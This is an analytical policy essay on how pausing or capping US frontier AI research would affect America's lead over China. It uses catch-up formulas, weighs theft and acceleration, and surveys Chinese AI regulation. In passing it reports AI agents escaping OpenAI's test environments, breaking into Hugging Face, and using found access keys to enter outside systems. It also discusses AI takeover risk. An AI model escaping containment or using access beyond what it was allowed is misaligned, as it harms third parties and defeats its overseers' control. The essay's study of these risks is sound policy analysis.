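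Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the towing argument in *How to pace the US frontier* to defend domestic rules. They argue that if American development slowed, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal. According to the AI Futures Project, a developer can also learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it, reading the papers about it and hiring the people who built it. Ideas spread in both directions this way, and the group thinks this explains why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

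### A simple model of catching up

A short formula can illustrate the cases between the two scenarios, though it is not a forecast. It measures progress in months at today's normal pace and assumes that, without a slowdown, both countries make one month of progress per calendar month, so the lag stays constant. Let L be the American lead in months. Let s be the fraction of normal speed that American labs keep, which is 0 in a full pause and 0.5 at half speed. Let d be the dependence share, the fraction of Chinese progress that would disappear if American models stopped improving.

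The homegrown part of Chinese progress continues as before, while the towed part slows with the Americans:

Chinese speed = (1 − d) + d × s

Subtracting the American speed, s, leaves (1 − d)(1 − s), which is how much of the lead disappears each month. Chinese labs therefore draw level after

L / ((1 − d)(1 − s)) months

With a lead of seven months, the average that Epoch found for 2023 to 2025, the formula gives these results:

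| Dependence share (d) | Months to parity in a full pause | Months to parity at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (China on its own course) | 7 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 9.3 | 18.7 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 28 | 56 |

If d were 1, Chinese labs would never catch up. If d were 0.27, Leech's guess for the share of Kimi K3's real gains that came from distillation, they would reach parity 9.6 months into a full pause. A rough calculation from research speeds gives a higher d. If a leading American lab is 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, as Parrack suggests, and the lag stays constant, Chinese labs must be getting about 47% of their progress from outside their own research (1 − 1/1.9). Some of that comes from university research and from one another's published models, which a slowdown in American labs would not cut off, so d is probably lower than 47%.

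The size of the lead matters as much as d. Every figure in the table falls by 43% if the lead is four months and rises by 29% if it is nine months, as in the forecast that Ahmed covered.

The formula also gives the longest delay the United States could accept without falling behind. A measure that sets American progress back by D months in total shortens the lead by (1 − d) × D months. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work, and wrote in September that coordinated pacing could provide the time without sacrificing the American lead. With a seven-month lead, a one-year delay would leave the United States level or ahead only if d were at least 0.42. A two-year delay would require a d of at least 0.71. Lifland thinks the problem requires something closer to five years, which would raise the minimum to 0.88. At lower values of d, Amodei's plan can work only if something else slows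 China, which is why he pairs it with chip controls and attempts at a deal.

### What each kind of slowdown would cost

The simplest way to apply the formula to a 90-day wait is to treat it as a complete three-month stop. The lead would then shrink from seven months to four if China's progress doesn't depend on the West's, or to five and a half if d is 0.5.

But a wait between model generations does not stop research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026, on LessWrong) defines a general version of this wait, called a deployment lag. Under a three-month lag, researchers may develop new models using only models that are at least three months old or no more capable than those of three months ago. The lag slows research only slightly while models do little of the work, but the effect grows as they do more. That is why, in Lifland's projections for a 60-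 to 90-day wait, the delay in automating nearly all white-collar work is roughly twice the delay in fully automating AI research.

Similarly, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping research on new capabilities at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. The table subtracts these delays from a seven-month lead, using the white-collar milestone for the two waits.

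| Measure | Delay to American progress | Lead left if d = 0 | Lead left if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Almost 7 months | Almost 7 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 4 weeks | About 6 months | 6.5 months |
| Complete three-month pause | 3 months | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait, kept up throughout | 3.5 to 5 months | 2 to 3.5 months | 4.5 to 5.3 months |
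| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year | None; China leads by 5 months | 1 month |

Most of the measures that companies have adopted or proposed would therefore not give China the lead. Even the legislated wait leaves Western labs some lead in every case shown, but the margin is small. If the lead were four months and d were 0, a five-month delay would put China a month ahead.

Of these measures, only the research cap provides anything like the time Amodei wants, and it could use up the whole lead. Larsen and Dean themselves think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up a more durable system, such as an international agreement.

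### Where the formula goes wrong

The dependence share would not stay constant. Distillation helps most when the teacher is well ahead, as Lambert observed, so Chinese labs would gain less from it as they drew level. Suppose dependence falls in proportion to the remaining gap, from d at the start to zero at parity. In a full pause, Chinese labs would then draw level after

L × (−ln(1 − d)) / d months

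With a seven-month lead and d starting at 0.5, this is 9.7 months instead of 14. Towing still gives the West extra time, but less than half as much as it would if the share were constant.

Passing a leader is also harder than matching one. A lab that has caught up has no better model to copy, so it must find out for itself which ideas work and pay for the failed experiments. If Parrack's figure of 1.9 is right, Chinese labs on their own would advance at about half the normal American speed. A pause that continued for six months after parity would then put China about three months ahead. American labs could use China's open models to catch up, just as Chinese labs use American models now.

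Followers do sometimes overtake leaders, however. Lawfare gives the example of Google, which published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. But unlike OpenAI, Chinese labs cannot buy whatever chips they can afford. Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, described Chinese labs, especially the start-ups, as short of both compute and capital.

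A shortage of chips could therefore slow China before American models run out of things to teach. If tighter controls cut the homegrown part of Chinese progress to a fraction c of its present speed, the time to parity becomes

L / ((1 − d)(c − s)) months

provided that c is greater than s. Take a seven-month lead and d = 0. With American labs at half speed, parity comes after 14 months at present, after 28 months if c is 0.75, and never if c is 0.5. In a full pause, cutting c to 0.5 only moves parity from seven months to 14, because even slow progress eventually catches up with none. Chip controls are thus a much better companion to a partial slowdown than to a long pause. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei asks Congress to pass the three chip measures proposed for the defence bill.

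All these calculations depend on Washington knowing how large the lead is. One objection Parrack considers is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. This is a serious worry because published estimates of the lag in public models differ by several months, and American testers can examine a Chinese model only after its release. One remedy is to keep part of the lead in reserve. If the United States resolved to resume at full speed once its lead fell to three months, a seven-month lead would allow a full pause of four months at d = 0, or eight at d = 0.5. This only works if labs can restart quickly and if someone measures the gap often enough to notice when it has shrunk.

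### Slower releases or slower research

The formula treats American progress as a single quantity. But Chinese labs can distil only the models they can query, while the American lead in research depends on the models that companies use internally. Different measures slow these two groups by different amounts.

If American companies held every new model back for an extra three months but continued their internal work, the part of Chinese progress that comes from distilling American models would stall for those months. If that part is a share d of Chinese progress, the internal American lead would grow by 3 × d months, or a month and a half at d = 0.5. This possibility attracts mtslive, who imagines the public frontier slowing while American companies keep their lead. The companies would lose sales, and Chinese labs could still distill older models.

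Delaying the release of new models protects the Western lead more than any other measure, but it does the least to prevent loss of control, because a lab can still use an unreleased model to help build its successor. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's test environments, so a later release date would not have prevented the attack.

A research cap, by contrast, can shift compute from research to customers. In one example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. Work that does not add capabilities, including safety research, rises from 4% to 11%. The Institute for Progress also proposes moving compute and talent from automated AI research to uses such as deployment if that research crosses a risk threshold. Both proposals use some of the time to benefit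 the public, but serving more customers also creates more traffic, which makes distillation harder to detect.

Under a cap, companies could keep releasing models they had already finished, so distillers would still have new models to learn from for a while. If American labs had about three and a half months of unreleased progress, as with Claude Mythos Preview, Chinese labs would keep advancing at their usual speed for that long, even during a full pause on American research. That would halve a seven-month internal lead before Chinese labs began to slow. At d = 0.5, they would reach parity after 10.5 months instead of 14.

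Elifland and romeo distinguish waits that apply only to a company's internal use of a new model from uniform waits that also apply to outside use. An internal-only wait could let a Chinese lab train on a new American model's answers before the company that made the model is allowed to use it for research. Delaying release as well would avoid this. They consider compute caps about as good as waits, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect in the long run.

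Another proposal would set limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first phase of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on such limits and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but noted that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. The limits would therefore miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

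Such a limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning and to look for better training methods while they waited. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could game the measure by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. They still think the limit would help, though less than other kinds of pacing. As more progress escapes the limit through these loopholes, American labs lose less ground to China but also gain less time for safety work.

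### The case that slowing is affordable

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that the kinds of safety rules legislators have debated, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cost too little to affect the race. These laws require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find.

Alexander estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, have yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company, which would pay higher salaries. That is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% of training costs in all. He adds perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits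 and chips that report their location. An American model that would have been ten times as large as China's best would then be about 9.8 times as large.

Under the square-root rule, 2% less compute slows research by about 1%. By the catch-up formula, a seven-month lead would then shrink by less than four days a year, even if China's progress did not depend on the West's at all. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion much.

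The cost estimate covers paperwork and testing, not a deliberate slowdown, so it leaves out the main drawback of a 60- to 90-day wait, which is the lost time. Alexander accepts that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially would be a different matter, particularly if they arrived when China had solved its chip shortage, which he expects in the 2030s. He also thinks modest rules now could prevent harsher ones later, because governments overreact after disasters. A rule that halved the chance of a disaster for 1% of training costs would probably be worth having.

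Parrack defends actually slowing down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Its agents also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, collected US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. Parrack argues that if a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, labs might progress as fast as they would by sprinting, or even faster.

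If his argument is right, a slowdown would give up less of the lead, but probably still some of it. If a rule delays a lab by three months but prevents a forced pause of two months, the net delay is one month. Nobody has shown which setbacks a slower schedule would have prevented, and not all of them affect the lead in the same way. A failed training run sets research back, whereas a cancelled release mostly loses revenue and may even help the lead by depriving distillers of a model. A failure at OpenAI also delays the American frontier only if no other American lab is equally far along.

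### Stolen weights

Theft could also erase the lead in a day. A model's weights are files, and a thief who copied them would have the whole model, including abilities the developer had not released or had placed behind filters. Distillation passes on only part of the original model's abilities. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take it by stealing weights, copying research secrets or distilling models. He cites RAND's 2024 finding that the leading labs were not on course to secure themselves against a state and would probably need help to do so.

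Suppose, with invented odds, that the United States has a seven-month lead and a 50% chance of losing all of it to theft. The expected lead is three and a half months. If a slowdown shortened the lead by two months but gave the labs time to cut the chance of theft to 20%, the expected lead would rise to four months (80% of five). If the labs used the time for something else and the chance of theft stayed at 50%, the expected lead would fall to two and a half months.

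A pause also makes any theft more serious. A stolen model soon falls behind the newest one when research continues at full speed, but during a pause it remains as good as anything the Americans have. But Lifland and colleagues are right that a country that slows earlier has less powerful models to steal.

Some safety rules also improve security. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and Alexander notes that a data centre built to contain hostile AI systems also keeps out Chinese spies. Tight security also slows research. The AI Futures Project thinks that if a government moved researchers to a military base and banned their phones, many would quit. A lab that is already slowing down can accept such delays more easily than one racing to stay ahead.

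Even a successful theft would not make the two countries equal. China would still need chips to run the stolen model, and the weights alone would not give it the knowledge to build the next one. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both research secrets and finished models and still trails by three to six months through 2028, because it has less compute. This forecast depends on the group's own assumptions, including that American research keeps advancing.

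### When a few months become worth more

The case against slowing is strongest if AI is speeding up AI research, because a lead of a few months then represents more progress than it used to. The most striking evidence of such a speed-up comes from OpenAI's pretraining losses, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had published the losses of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of its own code. The losses are measured in log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better.

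Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the results, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, a seven-month lead amounts to a 0.091 difference in log-perplexity, which would have taken just over four years of progress at the old rate.

That conversion is valid only for pretraining loss at one company, and something less dramatic than self-improvement may have caused the break. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, on chips that were already available. That would be a one-time catch-up, which cannot continue at the same rate.

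Capability scores give some support to the idea of one-off jumps. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each lab sped up once, so the two doublings do not multiply into a fourfold speedup of the frontier. Anthropic may have made the same improvement to reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

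Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, nevertheless takes a separate METR study of Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, and as moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Better models do more research, which produces better models, but each round could yield smaller gains than the last. For him the crux is whether this feedback loop can accelerate without more chips.

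A slowdown would concede much more if AI research accelerates in a self-reinforcing loop than if it speeds up in one-off jumps. After a single doubling of research speed, a seven-month lead represents twice as much progress as before, and then stops growing. If research speed kept doubling every six months, the same lead would represent four times as much progress after one year and sixteen times as much after two. The leader would also always be working more than twice as fast as a follower seven months behind on the same curve. Losing three months of lead would then be a much larger concession than it is today.

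*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, from the Asia Society, disputes that any short lead could be decisive. It argues that AI development has no finish line and that rivals will copy each advance, and it notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The nuclear comparison is reassuring only if AI progress stays roughly steady. AI may help build better AI, so the leader's progress could keep accelerating. The Soviet Union did not face that problem, because atomic bombs did not help design better ones.

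Acceleration would also lower d, because Chinese labs would have less need to learn from American models once their own AI systems could do most of their research. Their shortage of chips would matter more, because it would limit how many automated researchers they could run. The West would therefore concede the most by slowing alone if it waited until both sides had automated their research. Slowing for a few months before then would concede less capability, but safety researchers would have to spend that time on weaker models, from which they might learn less about the dangerous ones.

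## What would the West concede if its lead shrank or passed to China?

What the West would concede by slowing down depends on how much the gap with China changes. The American lead could shrink but survive. The two sides could reach parity, with each matching the other's best model within weeks. Or China could take a lasting lead that Western labs could not overcome after returning to full speed.

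Most current proposals would shrink the American lead, while a research cap that delayed American labs by a year could bring rough parity or a Chinese lead. A Chinese lead would be less likely to last if Chinese labs had relied heavily on American models, because they would slow down once they were ahead. Even if the two countries' models were equally capable, the United States could run far more copies as long as the chip controls held.

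### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic has made the most detailed case that losing the lead would be grave. In May 2026 it published two scenarios for the US–China competition in 2028, when it expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In one, Washington tightens the chip controls and stops distillation. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls.

| | Washington acts | Washington does not act |
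|---|---|---|
| Model capability | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| Use at home | AI transforms American finance, healthcare and science | China puts slightly weaker models to work faster, including in its army |
| Sales abroad | Chinese firms compete only in a narrow group of autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
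| Cyber security | Democracies close many of the holes that Chinese hackers use | Chinese hackers get further into critical infrastructure |

Anthropic worries most about a political risk, that powerful AI could remove a limit on dictators' power. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish others, and some of those enforcers refuse or rebel. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei adds that even if Chinese projects kept control of their AI, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. In November he gave this as a reason to reject a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

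But the bad scenario in Anthropic's paper resembles the present, with Chinese models a few months behind, roughly where CAISI and Epoch already put them. The good scenario requires a lead that, on Epoch's measure, the United States has held only briefly. A wait that shortened the US lead by five months would leave the country in the bad scenario, but so would continuing as it is now. If the lead were 12 to 24 months to begin with, the same wait would still leave a lead of at least seven months. The paper is therefore a better argument for chip controls than against a modest slowdown.

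### A lead as time to spend

A lead can also give the leader time to slow down. "The Free World Must Prevail", a section of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, argues that the leader can "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or moving much of its compute to alignment research. Aschenbrenner thinks a leader two years ahead could do this, but one only two months ahead would almost certainly race on.

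A longer lead allows more safety work. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) envisages ten years for this work with strong international cooperation. He also describes a plan in which the US government secures one to three years for focused safety work, and a weaker plan in which a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months, then hands the work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps shakily. The current American lead over China is about as long as that company's lead, and far shorter than Lifland thinks the work requires.

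According to Bauschard, Amodei's rule is that democracies can slow down by no more than the size of their lead. In his September essay, Amodei says he would use the time to study today's models, which he calls a "gold mine of insight" into how alignment succeeds and fails, and to give the public longer to decide how society should use AI.

If the United States spends five months of a seven-month lead on alignment, though, it can't also use those months for military or commercial advantage. Amodei has accepted this objection. He told ChinaTalk that opponents of AI legislation made an "absolutely correct" argument when they said that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down.

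### Military and cyber power

Aschenbrenner's main military example is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He credits this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive.

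Aschenbrenner's figures imply a much smaller advantage from the leads at issue here. If military technology advanced at ten times its normal speed, a seven-month lead would equal about six years of ordinary progress. For that lead to equal 20 years, technology would have to advance at about 34 times its normal speed. He does argue that "mere months" could decide the outcome if AI improved fast enough, because the leader would have superhuman systems while its rival's were still roughly human-level. But that claim is about a future intelligence explosion, and the Gulf War is not evidence for it.

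Bauschard asks how a better model would lead to an army's defeat, and compares the argument that it would to an incomplete chain in a school debate. Somebody still has to design the drones, find the minerals, build the factories and train the units. He also asks whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, defeats countermeasures, and lasts beyond the next model release. A higher place on a leaderboard would not matter much, but a gap that left American weapons open to undetectable cyberattacks would.

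There is some historical support for expecting armies to adopt AI slowly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws on his research into more than ten general-purpose technologies, all of which spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic expects a government to field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that Anthropic's source for this is a discussion of development cycles in the Ukraine war, and that people have oversold AI's role in drones there.

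Ding has the better evidence on anything that needs factories and trained soldiers. He is less convincing on how AI itself might change the pace at which it spreads. He concedes that self-improving AI could spread faster than electricity did, but answers with a single OpenAI experiment, in which three engineers spent their Fridays cleaning up poor AI-written code. The experiment took place before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer.

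A lead of a few months already matters in hacking, which doesn't require factories. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. A seven-month lead can give defenders up to seven months to make such repairs before Chinese hackers get an equally strong tool. A smaller lead would shorten that time, and parity would eliminate it. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese lab developed such a tool first, the Chinese government would be able to use it first. Ding finds some merit in this warning because Chinese rules require companies to report certain software flaws to the state, though the rules may not cover AI labs. He doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

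The head start helps only if defenders can use the model. A slowdown that withheld finished models from them would waste the head start, but a cap on research would let them keep patching.

### Markets and the use of AI

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring an advantage rivals can't overcome. It describes China as betting on adoption by staying close behind, making models cheap, and building them into factories, devices and other countries' infrastructure. If China is right, a lead of a few months in model capability matters less than Americans think.

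China's "AI+" initiative aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by the end of the decade, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which calls these targets vague and hard to measure. China's strengths in manufacturing are more concrete. It makes many of the world's robots and connected devices and controls much of the supply of the magnets and batteries inside them. Beijing could use that control to delay American robots and self-driving vehicles, however good the American AI models were.

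China may not achieve its ambitions, however. Ding finds that it has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is worse at spreading technologies than at developing them. For example, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong domestic providers such as Alibaba. Rhodium Group points out that China's strategy also depends on selling abroad, and the United States and its allies could agree on security standards that shut out Chinese connected devices.

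Many buyers already choose Chinese models that are a few months behind the frontier because they are cheap and nobody can withdraw them. Even American companies send routine work to such models and pay for frontier ones only when a task is hard. A smaller American lead would therefore mostly threaten sales at the top of the market. Parity would threaten those sales more, and a lasting Chinese lead could cost American labs the premium prices that fund their next models.

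Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both ways of winning: reaching superintelligence first, and publishing the open model that everyone else builds on. His concern about open models is reasonable because a developer cannot recall one after release. But slowing research need not slow the use of existing models, and a research cap would free chips to run them. If adoption matters as much as the Chinese strategy assumes, this extra capacity would be a gain to weigh against the lost months.

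Sudden interruptions may do more commercial damage than a steady slowdown. According to Rhodium Group, customers and foreign governments became more wary of depending on closed American models after Washington's export controls forced Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Rules that companies and customers can plan for would at least avoid such a shock.

### Rules and political values

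Anthropic says a large lead would let democracies set the rules for AI and give the United States leverage over China. Aschenbrenner cites the precedent of nuclear weapons, where the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear power if they accepted limits on the spread of weapons. A smaller lead would give the United States less leverage, and at parity it would have little to offer that China could not build.

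Nobody can say how much leverage each month of lead gives the West. The White House agreed on an incident hotline with Beijing when the lead was only months long, so some cooperation is possible without a large lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the effort to get ahead has blocked progress on international rules, because no global safety regime can work without China. Technical standards also often depend on whose equipment is in use. According to Rhodium Group, Chinese firms prove a technology at home and then use that success to shape global standards in their favour. A better American AI model would do little to stop that in wireless networks.

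The argument about political values covers repression inside China and its spread abroad. Anthropic's main example of repression inside China is Xinjiang, where the authorities have used facial recognition and mass data collection against ethnic minorities without needing the world's best language model. Better AI could make such a system cheaper and harder to escape, but the Chinese government needs only a good enough model, even if the Americans get one first. Shortening the American lead would therefore change little inside China. A longer lead would delay better tools for repression, but it would prevent them only if the United States could stop China from ever building them.

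Anthropic argues that Chinese surveillance exports have already helped autocrats abroad stifle dissent. Ding doubts that such exports turn other countries authoritarian. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare that idea to the earlier American hope that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and Yoo and Mueller see no better reason to think Chinese infrastructure will make free countries repressive. Both claims can be true, and together they suggest that a Chinese lead would strengthen existing dictatorships more than it would create new ones.

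### Who benefits from the race story

Some critics think American companies have exaggerated the stakes for their own benefit. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story back to 2017. Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities across the board) and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he warned them about Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Soon after his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion,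 mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres.

Anthropic has a financial interest in tighter export controls, which would weaken its Chinese rivals. Karpf notes that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and claims a potential market of $30 trillion. This interest does not make its claims false, and other companies profit from the opposite view. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls the controls "misguided".

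Transformer's evidence about China itself is more useful. The AI+ plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute. Officials compare AI to electricity and the steam engine, not to a weapon. Some Chinese companies do want AGI, and the founder of Z.ai repeated that goal to his staff in July, according to Rhodium Group. But the evidence counts against the idea that Beijing is now racing to seize a decisive advantage. It is less useful for predicting what the Chinese government would do if one of its companies took the lead.

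### When a short lead would become permanent

The most dire predictions assume that a short lead in very advanced AI would become permanent. Anthropic says the competition has no finish line, yet it also calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and hopes to "lock in" a lead. It reasons that a compute advantage compounds as models help build their successors.

A lead could become permanent in this way only if AI research kept accelerating, so that the follower never caught up, or if the leader turned better models into military or economic power quickly enough to hold its rival back and was willing to use that power. The evidence on acceleration is mixed. The second possibility is supported only by arguments, such as Aschenbrenner's prediction that swarms of tiny drones and better sensors could disable a rival's nuclear forces.

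Bauschard finds that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating the same systems as tools that governments can control when he turns to China. An AI strong enough to make factories, alliances and armies irrelevant would also be the hardest to control, so the country that built it first might not decide how it was used.

A large American lead could be dangerous too. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing believed American companies were about to gain a permanent advantage, it might attack their data centres or move against Taiwan, which makes their most advanced chips. Chinese leaders would also have a reason to act early if they believed Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear forces. A smaller lead would reduce that danger. But the danger depends on the same assumption that the lead would be permanent, since Beijing would have little reason to start a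 war over an advantage it expected to erase within months.

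## How safety-minded is Chinese AI policy?

People who oppose a unilateral Western slowdown often assume that Chinese developers would be less careful with a dangerous model than American ones. How careful they are depends partly on what their government requires. Beijing regulates AI services more tightly than Washington does, and companies in China must register a public chatbot before launching it. But the binding rules mostly control political content and protect consumers. Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control in increasingly concrete terms, though almost always in documents without legal force.

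The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it is easy to confuse different aims. An official who calls a model *anquan* may mean that it will not criticise the Communist Party, that it will not leak users' data or harm a child, or that it will not resist a shutdown or help terrorists build a weapon. A government can be strict about one of these and lax about the others.

### What the law requires

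China has no national law devoted to AI, as the business magazine Caixin (2026) noted in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*. Instead, regulators have issued rules for particular services and problems. The most important regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship.

| Measure | Date | Legal force | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Binding | Control of political content, some consumer protection |
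| Labelling rules for AI-generated content | In force September 2025 | Binding | Letting people recognise AI-made material |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Binding, but its AI clause adds no new duties | General support and supervision |
| AI ethics review measures | Issued April 2026 | Binding | Review of research projects |
| Rules on AI companions | In force July 2026 | Binding | Users' wellbeing, especially children's |
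| Guidelines on AI agents | Issued May 2026 | Guidance | Security and users' control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Advice | All three aims, including prevention of catastrophe |

The 2023 measures apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values". If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. In practice, these last two requirements cover any general-purpose chatbot.

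The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A lab could therefore train a model much stronger than anything on sale, and use it to help build the next one, without registering it. Amodei's proposed speed limit is aimed at this kind of internal use.

Under the labelling rules, providers must mark AI-made text, images, sound and video with a visible label for people and hidden data that software can read. The CAC enforces these rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the agency penalised apps for violations during 2026, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI.

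The amended Cybersecurity Law is the only one of these measures that China's legislature passed, and it does the least. Its new AI clause supports research and promises better ethical norms and risk monitoring, but creates no new legal requirements, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Its publisher, Concordia AI, is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and is a leading English-language source on Chinese policy.

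The ethics measures, issued by the industry ministry and nine other bodies on April 2, 2026, reach furthest into research. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees that review AI projects before work begins, and certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. A draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China). It is unclear how much the committees will restrain a frontier lab, because two state-backed institutes are still developing the risk assessment standards.

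### One chatbot's path through registration

Before launching a new chatbot, a Chinese company tests the model against the standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*. The standards committee TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, published the first version in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The numbers below come from the 2024 version.

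The company first samples each source of training data and discards any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from what remains, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company also compiles a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords.

Next it writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight risks concern violations of core socialist values, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, harming national unity, or promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity.
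- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age.
- Five concern commercial wrongs, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets.
- Seven concern harm to individuals, including their health, privacy and reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The company puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the chatbot, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the chatbot must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 15 of another 300 on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and political institutions. The limit on refusals stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

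The company then sends its results, keywords and questions to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials there question the chatbot themselves before the national office decides. If the chatbot passes, the company can launch it and must display its registration number.

A company must pass this test before it can legally offer its chatbot to the public, but the test is poorly suited to catching catastrophic failures. The 31 risks it covers do not include a model deceiving its testers or resisting a shutdown. The pass mark also works better for common, minor faults than for rare, severe ones. If a model gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 questions has only a 9.5% chance of including at least one such answer (1 − 0.9999^1000). Even then, the model could pass, because the standard allows 100 unacceptable answers.

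AI Safety in China found that China's first national standards on AI security, drafted by TC260, continued to focus on current harms rather than emerging risks from frontier models.

The registration standard is formally only a recommendation, but officials use it to decide whether a company has met its legal duty under the 2023 measures. Beijing could therefore make tests for dangerous capabilities compulsory in practice by adding them to the standard, without waiting for an AI law.

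### Protecting consumers and children

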